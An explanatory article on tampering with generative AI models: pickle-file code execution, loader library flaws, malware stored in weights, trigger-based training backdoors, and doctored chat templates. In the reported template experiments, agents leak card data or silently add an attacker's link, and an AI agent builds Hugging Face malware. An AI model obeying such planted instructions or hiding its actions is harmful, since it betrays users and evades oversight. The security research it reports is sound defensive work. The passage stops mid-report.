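# Malicious code and backdoors in generative AI models, and how the models themselves can be secured

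## What a generative model consists of and where it can be altered

A generative AI model is software that learns patterns from a very large collection of examples and uses them to produce new text, images, sound, video or program code. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, image generators, and AI agents that write software or handle email for people all run on generative models. Some companies keep their models on their own servers and sell access to them. Others publish theirs for anyone to download and modify, usually through a model hub, which is a public site such as Hugging Face where people share models.

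Many people and organisations may handle a model before anyone uses it, and many of them could change it. Some changes are ordinary malicious code, which security teams have searched for for decades. Others alter what the model has learned, and a virus scanner will not detect these because they contain no code.

### Weights and the rest of the package

Conventional software is a list of instructions that programmers write and other programmers can read. A generative model is instead a network of small processing units arranged in layers, and each connection between two units has a strength, called a weight. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the model works through examples during training, and when it makes mistakes an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. After training, the weights determine how the model behaves. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights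 saved at any point in training.

Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, released in 2024, has about 8 billion weights. At 16-bit precision each weight takes up two bytes, according to Lenovo's sizing guide for language models, so the file is about 16 GB. It holds a very long table of numbers, and reading them would not reveal what the model does, because no single number stands for a fact or a rule. A reviewer who suspects an ordinary program of leaking passwords can look for the lines of code that do it, but a weight file has no such lines. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) describes model files as "large, opaque, and hard to inspect".

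The weights rarely travel alone. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) counts configuration files as part of the model, and Natanzi and Tang add several more items. A typical model package contains, besides the weights:

- settings, which record such things as the number of layers
- a tokenizer, which cuts text into short pieces and gives each piece a number, because the network can only compute with numbers
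- a chat template, a short script that arranges the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the earlier replies into the single text that the model processes
- sometimes program code, for models that standard software cannot run by itself

People also share adapters, small add-on sets of weights (often of a type called LoRA) that change the behaviour of a larger model.

An attacker can exploit each of these components. Natanzi and Tang point out that a malicious adapter can change a model's behavior without altering the original weights. An altered tokenizer can split dangerous strings differently, and a model's page on a hub can include code that runs when someone loads the model. Verifying the 16 GB weight file therefore covers nearly all of the bytes but leaves the other components unchecked.

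### Harmful code and harmful behaviour

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) begins by noting that a language model consists of weights and code that uses them to produce answers, and that an attacker can tamper with either. Tampering with the weights causes harm in quite a different way from tampering with the code.

An attacker can hide harmful code in a model's files, and the computer that opens them runs it, perhaps while loading the model and before anyone has typed a question. The code can then do whatever its permissions on that computer allow, such as copying data or giving the attacker a way back in later. The model itself may still work normally. Malware scanners can look for such code, and safer file formats remove much of the problem.

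Harmful behaviour is encoded in the numbers in the weight file, which can make a model recommend insecure code, for example, or give a false answer on one subject. The computer still runs the standard software and multiplies these numbers correctly, so even a well-secured server will run the model normally.

This distinction depends on how the harm comes about, and the location of the alteration is a poor guide to that. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (New Zealand's NCSC, 2026), guidance released with seven other national cyber security agencies, describes malware that attackers store in pieces among a model's weights. This malware is harmful code, even though it sits in the weights, because it does nothing until a program reassembles and executes it. A doctored chat template is a script, but it can cause harm through the model's behaviour if it adds instructions to the text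 that the model processes.

### Backdoors, triggers and poisoning

Bad behaviour is most troublesome when it stays hidden. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) showed how this works with a harmless experiment in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They continued training a partly trained open model with 6.9 billion weights, mixing ordinary documents with some that taught it to switch from English to German after a set phrase. The finished model wrote in English as before, but switched to German when the phrase appeared.

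Switching to German is the backdoor here, meaning a hidden behaviour that appears only under a chosen condition. The phrase is the trigger, the condition that activates the behaviour. Placing the special documents in the training data is called poisoning. A real attacker would want a more harmful behaviour, but the structure would be the same. The model has in effect learned a rule of the form "if this appears, do that", which exists only as a pattern spread through the weights.

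Souly and colleagues measured the result in three ways: how often the model switched language when the trigger was present, how often it stayed in English when the trigger was absent, and how often it stayed in English after a phrase that only resembled the trigger. Together, these measures define a backdoor fairly precisely. Immediately after poisoning, the model almost always switched language when the trigger was present, and the other two rates had not fallen. Routine testing is therefore weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. A tester could ask thousands of ordinary questions, get sensible English every time, and conclude that the model is fine. An attacker will also pick a trigger that rarely appears in normal use, so that such testing is unlikely to find it.

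The terminology is not fully settled. NIST (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses "data poisoning" for attacks through the training data and "model poisoning" for attacks that directly change the weights or the training process. Microsoft uses "model poisoning" for any backdoor that an attacker trains into the weights. "Poisoning" by itself usually means data poisoning. Data poisoning and backdoors do not always occur together. Poisoned data may make a model worse, or skew it on one topic, without creating a trigger, and someone who holds the weights can install a backdoor without touching the original training data.

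### The stages of a model's life

Who could alter a model depends on the stage. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) divides the life of a language model system into 32 stages, with a new stage wherever there is a material change in who has access, what they can reach or how they reach it. It groups possible attackers into outsiders, insiders (such as data labelers), intermediaries (such as hub operators and software library maintainers) and end users. The scheme draws on existing literature and does not count incidents, so it shows where a model can be altered but not how often this happens. Eight broader stages are enough to follow a model from start to finish.

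Data collection is the most exposed stage. Developers gather much of their text from the public web, so anyone who can publish or edit a web page has some chance of getting text into a future model's training data. The workers who then clean, filter and label the data can also corrupt it. Batzolis and colleagues note that an attacker can falsify the records of where the data came from, too. These people can affect the model's weights only through the training data.

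In pretraining, the model acquires its general abilities from billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Only the developer's own engineers, and sometimes a company that rents out the computers, have direct access. Someone in that group could change the training program, the mix of data or a checkpoint. Anyone else would have to tamper with the data before pretraining begins. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that a developer cannot revise its pretraining choices once it has published the weights.

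Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples, to make it a polite assistant or a specialist in a field such as radiology. This stage involves more people. Some write example answers to sample questions, while others compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, and the developer trains the model towards these preferences. Batzolis and colleagues treat the two as separate stages because a dishonest answer-writer and a dishonest judge corrupt different things and call for different checks. Outside contractors often supply such data, and Souly and colleagues think an attacker could infiltrate them, though they add that the feasibility of this is less well studied than that of poisoning the web.

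A model may also be fine-tuned many times by different organisations. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) groups the risks by when they arise. The starting model may already contain a backdoor. During fine-tuning, an attacker may poison the training examples, or a customer may misuse a company's fine-tuning interface. Afterwards, the risk comes from the adapters and merged weights that people share. Natanzi and Tang warn that fine-tuning a model for a specialised subject can weaken its safety training even when no one intends harm.

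The next step is conversion to a smaller format, called quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. The 16 GB file shrinks to 8 GB at one byte per weight and to 4 GB at half a byte. Often a third party does this. Neural Magic, a company separate from Meta, cut Llama 3.1 8B from 16 bits per weight to 8 in *Meta Llama 3.1 8B FP8* (2024), and the smaller version averaged 65.90 on a set of standard tests against 66.47 for the original. That is a very good conversion by the usual measure, but the scores are no evidence about backdoors, which don't affect ordinary test results. Conversion also changes the stored numbers, so a downloader can no longer verify the new file by comparing it byte for byte with the developer's. An attacker can also prepare a model that behaves well at full precision but differently after someone converts it, a problem that Batzolis and colleagues list under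 this stage.

Uploading a model to a hub gives others partial control over it. The uploader decides what goes into the package, the hub's operator stores it, and anyone who steals the uploader's password could replace it. A cryptographic signature would let downloaders notice a replacement, but many models are unsigned because no signing standard has been widely adopted. When a developer retires a model, a stranger may also be able to claim the abandoned name, and software that still fetches the model by that name could then receive the stranger's files.

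Downloading a model and loading it are separate steps, though they feel like one. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, describes the usual routine: a developer picks a hub and a model, installs the software libraries that the model needs, and loads it, often fine-tuning it before use. The developer must therefore also trust the maintainers of those libraries. Any code hidden in the files can run when the model is loaded. Automatic updates repeat both steps, often without anyone reviewing the new version.

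Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, observe that people can modify a downloaded model with little outside oversight, and that a cloud provider's refusal rules and usage logs do not come with the file. The downloader may upload the changed version under a new name, and the next person may modify that version. After a few rounds of changes and uploads, it can be hard to tell whose model it is.

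The last stage is use. The organisation that runs the model builds a system around it. For example, OpenAI made ChatGPT by combining GPT-5 and other models with a chat window, web access and content processing. The organisation writes the standing instructions, connects the tools and can swap in a different model without users noticing. Users can normally only send messages, but they may influence the weights indirectly, because developers often collect feedback and may train the next version on it.

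How much an alteration matters at this point depends on what the model is allowed to do. A chatbot with a backdoor produces bad text, but a person still has to act on it. An agent can open files, run commands and spend money, and Zhang and colleagues note that it may do so before anyone reviews its actions. Because the software around the model runs the commands it writes, a backdoor in the model's behaviour can make the machine execute harmful commands even though the weight file contains no malware.

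### Tampering, theft and prompt injection

News reports tend to call several different events "hacking an AI". One is tampering, in which someone changes the model or its package. Two other problems leave the model unchanged.

One threat to a model is theft of its weights. An intruder may copy the weight file from a company's servers, or try to work out its contents from outside by sending many specially designed questions, which NIST calls model extraction. Extraction has partly worked on commercial models, and NIST cites researchers who recovered their internal dimensions and one layer. The owner loses a secret and perhaps a great deal of money, but the original model still gives users the same answers. Theft hardly matters for an openly published model, but tampering remains a serious threat.

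People also confuse prompt injection with backdoors, and more often. A language model receives its instructions and data as one run of text, with no reliable marker of which is which. NIST compares this to SQL injection, a flaw in which a database executes a visitor's input as a command. The attacker can type the malicious instruction directly or, in indirect prompt injection, plant it in a web page, email or document that the system will later fetch. Neither method changes the model's weights, so removing any planted document and starting a new conversation ends the bad behaviour, unless the system has saved the instruction in a separate memory. A backdoor is in the weights themselves, so it persists across conversations and is present in every copy of them.

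NIST's list of what an attacker might control is a useful way to sort attacks. Someone who controls the training data or the weights can make lasting changes to the model itself. Someone who controls only the questions, or the documents that a system looks up, can change the model's input on a given occasion. These attacks need different defenses, because filtering incoming documents will do little about a backdoor that was already in the model when a company received it, and even perfect verification of the weight file won't protect against a malicious email.

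## Code that runs when a model file is loaded

A running model is a set of linked objects in a computer's memory: layers, settings and weights. To share the model, the developer saves these objects to a file (serialization), and the recipient's computer reads the file and rebuilds the model (deserialization). Malware in a model file usually runs during deserialization.

### Why opening a file can run a program

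Pickle is the built-in format for saving objects in Python, the language most people use to work with models. People use it because it can save almost anything. Some objects are easier to recreate by repeating the steps that made them than to store as plain data, so a pickle file is a list of instructions that Python carries out in order as it reads. Some of these instructions call functions by name, and Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *PICKLEBALL* that a file can call nearly any function in Python, including ones that run commands on the computer. A normal model file calls functions that rebuild layers, but an attacker's file can also run a command before rebuilding the model as usual, so the user notices nothing.

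Security researchers have warned for more than a decade that loading a pickle file can run malicious code. Pickle spread anyway because it was convenient and because PyTorch, the main library for developing models, used it. Almost all the malicious models that researchers had found on Hugging Face by 2025 were pickle files, according to Kellas and colleagues.

The other route is program code included in the package, often for a good reason. The package's settings file names the network's design, and the loading library normally supplies the code for that design. Hugging Face's Transformers library, which most people use to load language models, has code for all the common designs. A developer who invents a new design has to put its code in the package, and nobody can use the model without running that code. Hugging Face's libraries won't run it unless the user turns on a setting called trust_remote_code,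 ideally after reading the code.

### Malicious uploads from 2024 to May 2026

In early 2024 the software company JFrog scanned Hugging Face for malicious models made with PyTorch or Keras, another library for building models. It found about a hundred, not counting false alarms, according to Vumetric's *Malicious AI models on Hugging Face backdoor users' machines* (2024). In that title, and in the title of JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, "backdoor" has its older meaning of a hidden way into the victim's computer, not a behavior the model has learned.

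The hundred models were less alarming than the headlines. Most looked like harmless demonstrations by researchers or curious users, according to an Ars Technica story that l33tdawg (2024) reposted as *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices*. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) puts the number of model repositories on Hugging Face at 555,755 in March 2024, so roughly one in 5,500 was on JFrog's list. It is more worrying that Hugging Face had detected none of them, as the Ars Technica story also reports.

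In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two more malicious models. Each contained a pickle file that would have connected the victim's machine to an outside computer and given that computer control. Hugging Face's scanner, Picklescan, had not marked either as unsafe. Picklescan worked from a list of dangerous functions, and researchers at another firm had already found some that were missing from it. It also failed on damaged files, and both of these files were damaged. Python can run harmful instructions from a damaged file before it reports an error.

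ReversingLabs thought the two models were probably a trial of a new method, since they did not imitate any popular model and PyTorch's standard loading function could not open them. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours of the report and changed Picklescan to handle damaged files. Hugging Face told ReversingLabs that it could ban pickle, do nothing, or look for a middle way that made the format as safe as possible, and it chose the last.

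A cruder attack in May 2026 appeared to reach many more people. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that imitated a real OpenAI model and copied its description almost word for word. It included a small program that users had to start themselves, which on Windows fetched software that steals passwords and other private data. The repository reached Hugging Face's trending list and showed over 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face took it down, but the number of victims may have been far smaller. According to Claw Times, HiddenLayer found that most of the 667 accounts that had liked the repository looked automated, and that the download count may also have been inflated. A safer file format would not have helped these users, because they ran an ordinary program by hand.

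### Flaws in the libraries that load models

Careful users kept the `trust_remote_code` setting off for protection. On 4 June 2026, the company Pluto Security disclosed that Hugging Face's Transformers library could run an attacker's code even with the setting off (SiliconANGLE, *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code*, 2026).

Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* traces the flaw to a feature that speeds up calculations with small add-on programs downloaded from Hugging Face. An entry in a model's settings file could make Transformers fetch one of these add-ons from an attacker's repository. The trust_remote_code setting controlled the code in the model's own package but not the add-ons. Transformers 5.3.0 ignores such entries in downloaded settings files and requires the user's permission for any add-on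 from outside an official collection.

Estimates of who was exposed vary. The official US record, NVD's *CVE-2026-4372 Detail*, lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. Pluto Security gives a narrower range, from 4.56.0 (August 2025) up to the fix, and only for users who had also installed an optional component. The narrower range is probably right, because Pluto Security identified the change that introduced the flaw. It counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions during those six months, but only about 1.7 million of the optional component. Pluto Security argues that requiring the component concentrated the risk rather than reducing it, since the component is most common on powerful servers that hold valuable passwords, but the requirement surely did both. Downloads also overstate the number of users, because automated systems reinstall the same software repeatedly.

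There is no sign that anyone used the flaw in an attack. An assessment of 26 May by the US cyber security agency CISA, listed in the public vulnerability database GCVE (2026), recorded no exploitation. In early September, an automated forecast in the same database put the chance of exploitation at about 0.5%.

Hugging Face released the fix on 4 March 2026, only nine days after Pluto Security first reported the problem. But the official record did not appear until 24 May, 81 days after the fix. Until then, the only public notice was a brief mention of a "security vulnerability" among other changes in the release notes. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up around 23% of weekly downloads.

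The next disclosure concerned Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and sound, which is downloaded about 7 million times a month. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026), published on 27 July, describes flaws in the library that also defeated trust_remote_code. Diffusers checked a package for custom code in one step and loaded the code in a later one, so any code that the check missed could run without permission. The flaws are listed as CVE-2026-44827 (severity 8.8 out of 10), CVE-2026-45804 (7.5) and CVE-2026-44513 (8.8). Exploiting CVE-2026-45804 requires very precise timing.

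Diffusers 0.38.0 moved the check to when the library loads the code. Zaban and Shani date the release to 30 April, while Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, gives 1 May. Either way, users who kept Diffusers up to date had the fix almost three months before the details were published.

Zaban and Shani found a related problem in Transformers, and Hugging Face has acknowledged it. After a user had approved a package's code, the library sometimes fetched a newer version and ran it with only a warning. Users can avoid this by specifying the exact version they have reviewed.

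PyTorch had a similar failure in April 2025, when researchers disclosed that a specially made file could run code even in the mode meant to prevent it. Pluto Security concludes that people should treat loading a model as running a program, whatever the safety settings. After three such failures in widely used libraries in little more than a year, that seems right. Data was also treated as code in July 2026, when an AI agent got into Hugging Face's internal systems through a malicious dataset, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). The company found no evidence of tampering with public models.

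### Malware from an AI agent

On 24 November 2026 JFrog reported a set of malicious packages that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested. *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) describes them in detail. The agent was ARTEX, an attack tool that runs on a language model, in this case GPT-5.4. Criminals had already used ARTEX to steal passwords and the certificates companies use to sign software (Ofonagoro, 2026, *ARTEX AI Agents Steal Credentials and Signing Certificates*). JFrog has not identified the person who directed the agent this time.

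The first package was labelled as a version of Meta's Llama 3.2 but contained a program meant to steal passwords and access keys and send them to a repository on Hugging Face. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the agent's own machine, apparently as a test, and published the operator's OpenAI key, database password and task list. These leaked files allowed JFrog to identify what had made the package.

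About five hours later, the same account, under a new name, published a second package. It contained only settings and code, with no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. JFrog found no stolen data from a real victim.

Existing defences would have stopped much of this. The first package carried the same harmful program in several places. Current versions of PyTorch block the pickle files by default, and Transformers blocks the attack in the chat template, although some other server software does not. Either package's own code could run only if the user had turned on trust_remote_code. The second package contained no pickle file for a pickle scanner to examine.

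### Formats that hold only numbers

The simplest remedy for pickle is a format with no instructions in it. Hugging Face released one, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file holds little besides the weights, and a program that opens it only has to copy numbers into memory. The format has been through independent security audits, and Kellas and colleagues treat it as secure. They also know of no dangerous operations in GGUF, a popular 2023 format for running language models.

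Researchers disagree about whether ONNX, a format developers use to move models between libraries, is safe. Casey and colleagues class it as unsafe. Kellas and colleagues know of no real attacks but say that attackers could abuse it in specific settings. In Casey and colleagues' example, the victim has to be tricked into loading extra information from the file or has to run a script from the attacker, so the danger is smaller than with pickle, where opening the file is enough to run malicious code.

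Developers have been slow to adopt the safe formats. Kellas and colleagues surveyed Hugging Face at ten points between January 2023 and March 2025, counting only repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. By the last survey, 44.9% of the 16,661 repositories still contained a pickle model. Repositories with only pickle models had more than 400 million downloads a month, and the number was rising. Many repositories offer both formats, because developers who convert a model to safetensors often keep the old file for users whose software needs it.

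The situation is better for large language models. Developers released Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 in safetensors. But people who fine-tune these models sometimes share the results with a pickle file that records their training settings, so a model first released in a safe format can later come with an unsafe file.

Converting a model to safetensors carries a risk, because a computer has to open the old file to make the new one. HiddenLayer found a way to hijack models through Hugging Face's conversion service, according to TechRadar's *AI models could be attacked, flawed by this Hugging Face security issue*. Safetensors also can't store the design of the network, as Casey and colleagues point out, so the package for an unusual model still needs to include program code.

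### Scanners and restricted loading

People who must use pickle have two main kinds of protection. A scanner checks a file for functions on a list of dangerous ones and raises an alarm if it finds any, so it tends to miss attacks that its makers did not foresee. A restricted loader calls only the functions on a list of permitted ones, and it tends to reject harmless models that use a function missing from the list.

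PyTorch has had a restricted loader since 2022 and has used it by default since version 2.6. To see how practical it is, Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 of the most popular pickle-only repositories. In 219 of them (15.4%), which together had 79.6 million downloads in a month, at least one model needed a function that the loader does not permit. Some developers turn the protection off. The makers of flair, a library for analysing text, did so because their own models would not load. A scanner flagged one flair model, with over a million downloads, as having suspicious contents. To confirm that it was harmless, the researchers had to read the model's operations and the library's source code, which few users would do.

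The tool PickleBall creates a separate list of permitted functions for each library. It analyses the library's source code to work out which functions a genuine model of that type could need, and blocks the rest. If a model refers to a forbidden function, PickleBall replaces it with an inert placeholder and stops the program only if something tries to use the placeholder. Making the list took a median of 14 seconds per library, and loading became about 2% slower.

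The researchers compared PickleBall with PyTorch's restricted loader and two scanners, ModelScan and ModelTracer. Hugging Face uses ModelScan, and ModelTracer is a research tool by Casey and colleagues that watches what a model does as it loads. The researchers used 252 presumably harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. Of the malicious models, 82 came from Hugging Face, and the researchers made the other two to test the scanners.

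| Tool | Type | Malicious models stopped (of 84) | Harmless models accepted (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | scanner | 75 | 236 |
| ModelTracer | scanner | 44 | 252 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | restricted loader | 84 | 157 |
| PickleBall | restricted loader | 84 | 201 |

Both restricted loaders stopped every malicious model. Both scanners missed some, and ModelTracer missed nearly half, mainly because it did not count reading and writing files as suspicious. The scanners might do worse in practice, since some scanner had already caught almost all the malicious models in the test.

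In blocking malicious models, both tools also rejected some harmless ones. PyTorch's loader accepted every harmless model from 12 of the libraries and none from the other four. PickleBall accepted some from all 16. Of its 51 wrong rejections, 44 involved two versions of YOLO, an image recognition library, largely because of inconsistent names in the model files. The researchers had chosen libraries that extend PyTorch's standard objects, so a typical user would probably see fewer rejections than the table shows.

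PickleBall stopped all 84 known attacks in the test, but an attacker might still be able to do harm using only the functions it permits. Kellas and colleagues leave that question open, though they know of no such attack. The libraries' source code also needed some manual preparation before the tool could analyse it. Still, the result strongly supports blocking whatever a model does not need, with scanning as an additional check.

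### Isolated loading

Scanners and restricted loaders work only if their developers correctly anticipated what a file might do, and the library flaws of 2025 and 2026 show that they often don't. Isolation limits the damage when these defenses fail. Pluto Security recommends loading models in a container, or closed-off environment, that has no passwords or keys, no outgoing network connection and access to as few files as possible. Malicious code may still run there, but there is little for it to steal and it cannot send anything out.

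Many organisations will find it impractical to block all network traffic, because their servers download models directly from Hugging Face. ThreatRoundup suggests letting such servers download from Hugging Face but not upload to it. This restriction would have stopped the November 2026 program from delivering stolen keys, even if it had run successfully on a victim's server.

None of these measures is designed to detect a change in what the model has learned. Kellas and colleagues explicitly exclude altered weights from the attacks that PickleBall addresses. The experimental model that switched from English to German would still do so after loading normally from a safetensors file in an isolated container.

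## Malware and instructions hidden elsewhere in the model package

Safetensors and similar formats stop a model file from running code as it loads, but the file can still contain code, because programs are stored as numbers and a weight file has room for billions of them. The package also contains a chat template, which can add text to every conversation. In November 2026 a researcher reported an attack on Hugging Face that hid malware in an unused part of the model file and used the template to try to get the user to run it.

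### Malware stored in the weights

Neural networks tolerate small errors in their weights, which is why quantization usually does little damage. This tolerance also makes it possible to hide other data in the weights. In *EvilModel*, Wang, Liu and Cui (2021) measured how much malware could be hidden in a 178 MB version of AlexNet, an early image recognition network, which they had trained to classify pictures of clothing. They replaced 36.9 MB of the model, about a fifth, with real malware, and after some retraining the loss of accuracy was within 1%.

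They then uploaded some of the altered models to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many antivirus engines. None of the 58 engines raised an alarm. But when the researchers uploaded eight of their malware samples in ordinary form, at least half of the engines recognised each one.

Small models had much less room for malware. In a further test on public image models, the 548 MB VGG19 kept its accuracy of 74.2% with 12.8 MB of malware embedded, while the accuracy of the 13.6 MB MobileNet fell from 71.9% to 0.1% with 7.1 MB. Today's language models are many times larger than any of these, so lack of space is unlikely to stop an attacker.

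Wang and colleagues pointed out that fine-tuning or compressing the model would break up malware stored in this way. Researchers at Sapienza University of Rome, the American research institute SRI and elsewhere designed MaleficNet to survive such changes. Their second paper on it, *Do You Trust Your Model?* (Hitaj, Pagnotta and colleagues, 2024), reports hiding megabytes of malware in models for images, text and audio without degrading their performance. The commercial scanner MetaDefender did not detect the malware, and neither did statistical tests on the weights, even when the tester knew how the method worked. The malware also survived fine-tuning and pruning (deleting less important weights).

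SRI's *A new security threat to AI models* describes malware hidden "in a way that is virtually undetectable" and says that no current system can detect it. These claims go further than the experiments, which showed that the scanners and statistical tests the researchers tried did not find the stored bytes. That is a real achievement, but the bytes do nothing until other code extracts and runs them, and defenders have much better ways of dealing with that code.

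### Storing malware is not the same as running it

In the EvilModel design, a program already on the victim's computer extracts the malware from the model. An attacker with such a program in place has already broken in, so the model is only a discreet way to deliver more malware. MaleficNet's demonstration, by contrast, extracted and ran the malware automatically when someone opened the file with the default loading function of popular libraries.

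That brings back the pickle problem, because the file has to contain instructions that run during loading. Wood and Stringer (2026), in *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models*, also assume that a small loading routine runs first, either through pickle or through program code in the package. They warn that this routine may look harmless to a scanner because it contains no malware itself. But a restricted loader should still refuse it for calling functions that are not on the loader's list of allowed functions, and a safetensors file cannot contain such a routine. Without the routine, the hidden bytes only make the weights slightly inaccurate.

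Another option is to watch what a model does when it runs, regardless of where malicious code is hidden. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) takes this approach and reports finding four samples of real malware on Hugging Face. One of them gave an outside computer control of the victim's machine, and Hugging Face removed that model within two days of it being reported.

Defenders can also destroy a hidden payload without finding it. Wood and Stringer do this by reordering the weights. Each layer of a network has thousands of units, and their order is arbitrary. If two units swap places and all their connections move with them, the network computes the same answers. After the reordering, a routine that reads the pieces of a program in a particular order will extract nonsense.

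Earlier versions of this defence shuffled units only within single layers or components, and reached less than two thirds of a language model's weights. Wood and Stringer found reorderings that run consistently through every layer. Combined with the local ones, these move all the weights, and extracting the hidden data then failed completely for the existing hiding methods they tested. The model's answers can change very slightly, because the order in which a computer adds numbers affects rounding. The resulting loss was smaller than the loss from quantization that is considered nearly lossless.

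An attacker might invent a method that survives reordering, but defenders seem to be ahead so far. *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (2026), which discusses both EvilModel and MaleficNet, concludes that many such methods are becoming less effective as the field matures. Wood and Stringer note that real attacks have typically kept malware outside the weights. Attackers have had little reason to use the weights, since there are simpler places to put malware.

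### How a chat template can mislead a model

A chat template combines the user's messages and the model's replies into a single text for the model. A chat window shows the messages and replies but not this text, so the user never sees anything the template adds.

A doctored template can also add instructions to the system message, where the organisation running the model normally puts its own standing instructions. Developers train models to give this message special weight, and a model cannot distinguish the organisation's instructions from those added by a stranger who repackaged the file.

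Most templates are small programs written in Jinja2, a language with conditions and loops. Developers have legitimate uses for these features, such as describing tools only when some are available. But an attacker can also write a condition that adds a harmful instruction whenever the user's message contains a certain phrase. This creates a backdoor with a trigger without changing the weights the developer released.

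Templates have also caused ordinary code execution. In 2024, researchers disclosed a flaw in llama-cpp-python, a library for running models, that let a template run commands on the computer. The library's maintainers fixed it by restricting what templates can do. The fix doesn't protect against added instructions, because templates are designed to add text.

The risk is greatest with GGUF files, which hold the template and the weights together. Developers usually publish full-precision weights, and volunteers convert them to the smaller GGUF files that people run at home. Users therefore often get the template from someone with no connection to the developer. Other formats usually keep the template in a separate file that is easier to inspect.

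*LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, July 2025), written for the company Pillar Security, described poisoned GGUF templates. Researchers from Pillar and Fujitsu then measured how well the attack works in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026). They tested 18 models from seven families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion weights. Each model answered 500 factual questions with the original template and with the doctored one, in both cases with and without the trigger. This design separates the effect of the backdoor from any effect of the trigger phrase itself.

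Average accuracy fell from 90% to 15% when the doctored template and the trigger were both present, but barely changed in the other conditions. The hidden instruction was to make plausible errors, and the models were good at producing ones that a reader who did not know the answer would have no reason to doubt. When asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, one model correctly answered a priest under normal conditions, but answered a doctor when the trigger was present.

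The researchers also tried to make the models include an attacker's web address in their answers. No model did so without the backdoor and trigger. With both, the average success rate was 90% for a visible address, 81% for one hidden in the formatting and 67% for an encoded one. The paper's summary reports a success rate of over 80%, which is true only of the first two.

Fogel and colleagues repeated the tests with three of the models on four inference engines, the programs that load and run models, to check whether the software mattered. Results differed by less than 5% on average, as one would expect, since each engine runs the template as written and passes the same text to the model.

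### Doctored templates in agents

Fogel and colleagues tested whether a template could also hijack agents by running 3,868 trials with three models on two standard agent security benchmarks. On one of them, AgentDojo, the attack succeeded in 61% of triggered trials for Mistral-8B, 69% for GPT-OSS-20B and 19% for Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger, the rate never exceeded 0.8%. Qwen's low rate is not very reassuring, because the model often ran out of space for its reasoning or concentrated on the user's task, and the researchers do not attribute the failed attacks to refusal.

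Defences against prompt injection did little. They mostly separate or label untrusted material such as emails and web pages, but a template's instruction arrives in the system message. One defence cut Mistral-8B's rate on the other test, Agent Security Bench, from 83% to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its ordinary tasks.

The two demonstrations with real agent software are more concrete, but very small. In all four trials with the trigger, a shopping agent sent a test customer's card details to the researchers' server and completed the purchase as usual. A programming agent added a link to an attacker's script to the web application it was building and did not mention the link in its explanation. Neither agent misbehaved in the trials without the trigger.

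Fogel and colleagues also found that models which follow instructions more reliably tend to be easier to attack in this way. They do not claim that one causes the other, but a causal link is plausible because the attack depends on the model obeying its system message, which better models do more reliably. If so, improving models' general ability won't solve the problem.

The researchers uploaded several doctored files to Hugging Face and removed them after its scanners finished without a warning. The scanners look for known malware, unsafe pickle files and similar dangers, but the template contained ordinary text and conditional statements. The researchers reported the problem to Hugging Face and to the makers of LM Studio, a desktop program for running models. Neither had committed to a fix when the paper appeared.

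### The Malspark scan of November 2026

All of this happened in laboratories. On 27 November 2026, Malspark, a small security project, published the first report of real attacks using such templates in models hosted on Hugging Face. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the site on 26 November. The scan found five malicious models from two accounts. The models had 2,428 downloads in total by 27 November.

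According to Local Model Watch's *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026), a Japanese account of the report, 226,310 of the repositories contained GGUF files, totalling 2.56 million gigabytes of weights. That was too much to download, so the scanner fetched only the start and end of each file. It examined 572,184 chat templates without running them. Düzgün then checked the suspicious cases by hand and set aside research samples and security tests, which left the five.

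| Account | Models | Downloads by 27 November | Intended victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mir2k | 2 | 1,946 | a person who runs a command that the model prints |
| timdedid | 3 (identical copies) | 482 | an agent with permission to run commands |

Mir2k attached a Windows program of about 11 MB to the end of each model file, after the weights. The software that runs GGUF models reads only the parts listed in the file's header, so it ignored the extra bytes and the models worked normally. The program, called ollie, can steal saved passwords, record keystrokes, watch through the webcam and use the computer to mine cryptocurrency.

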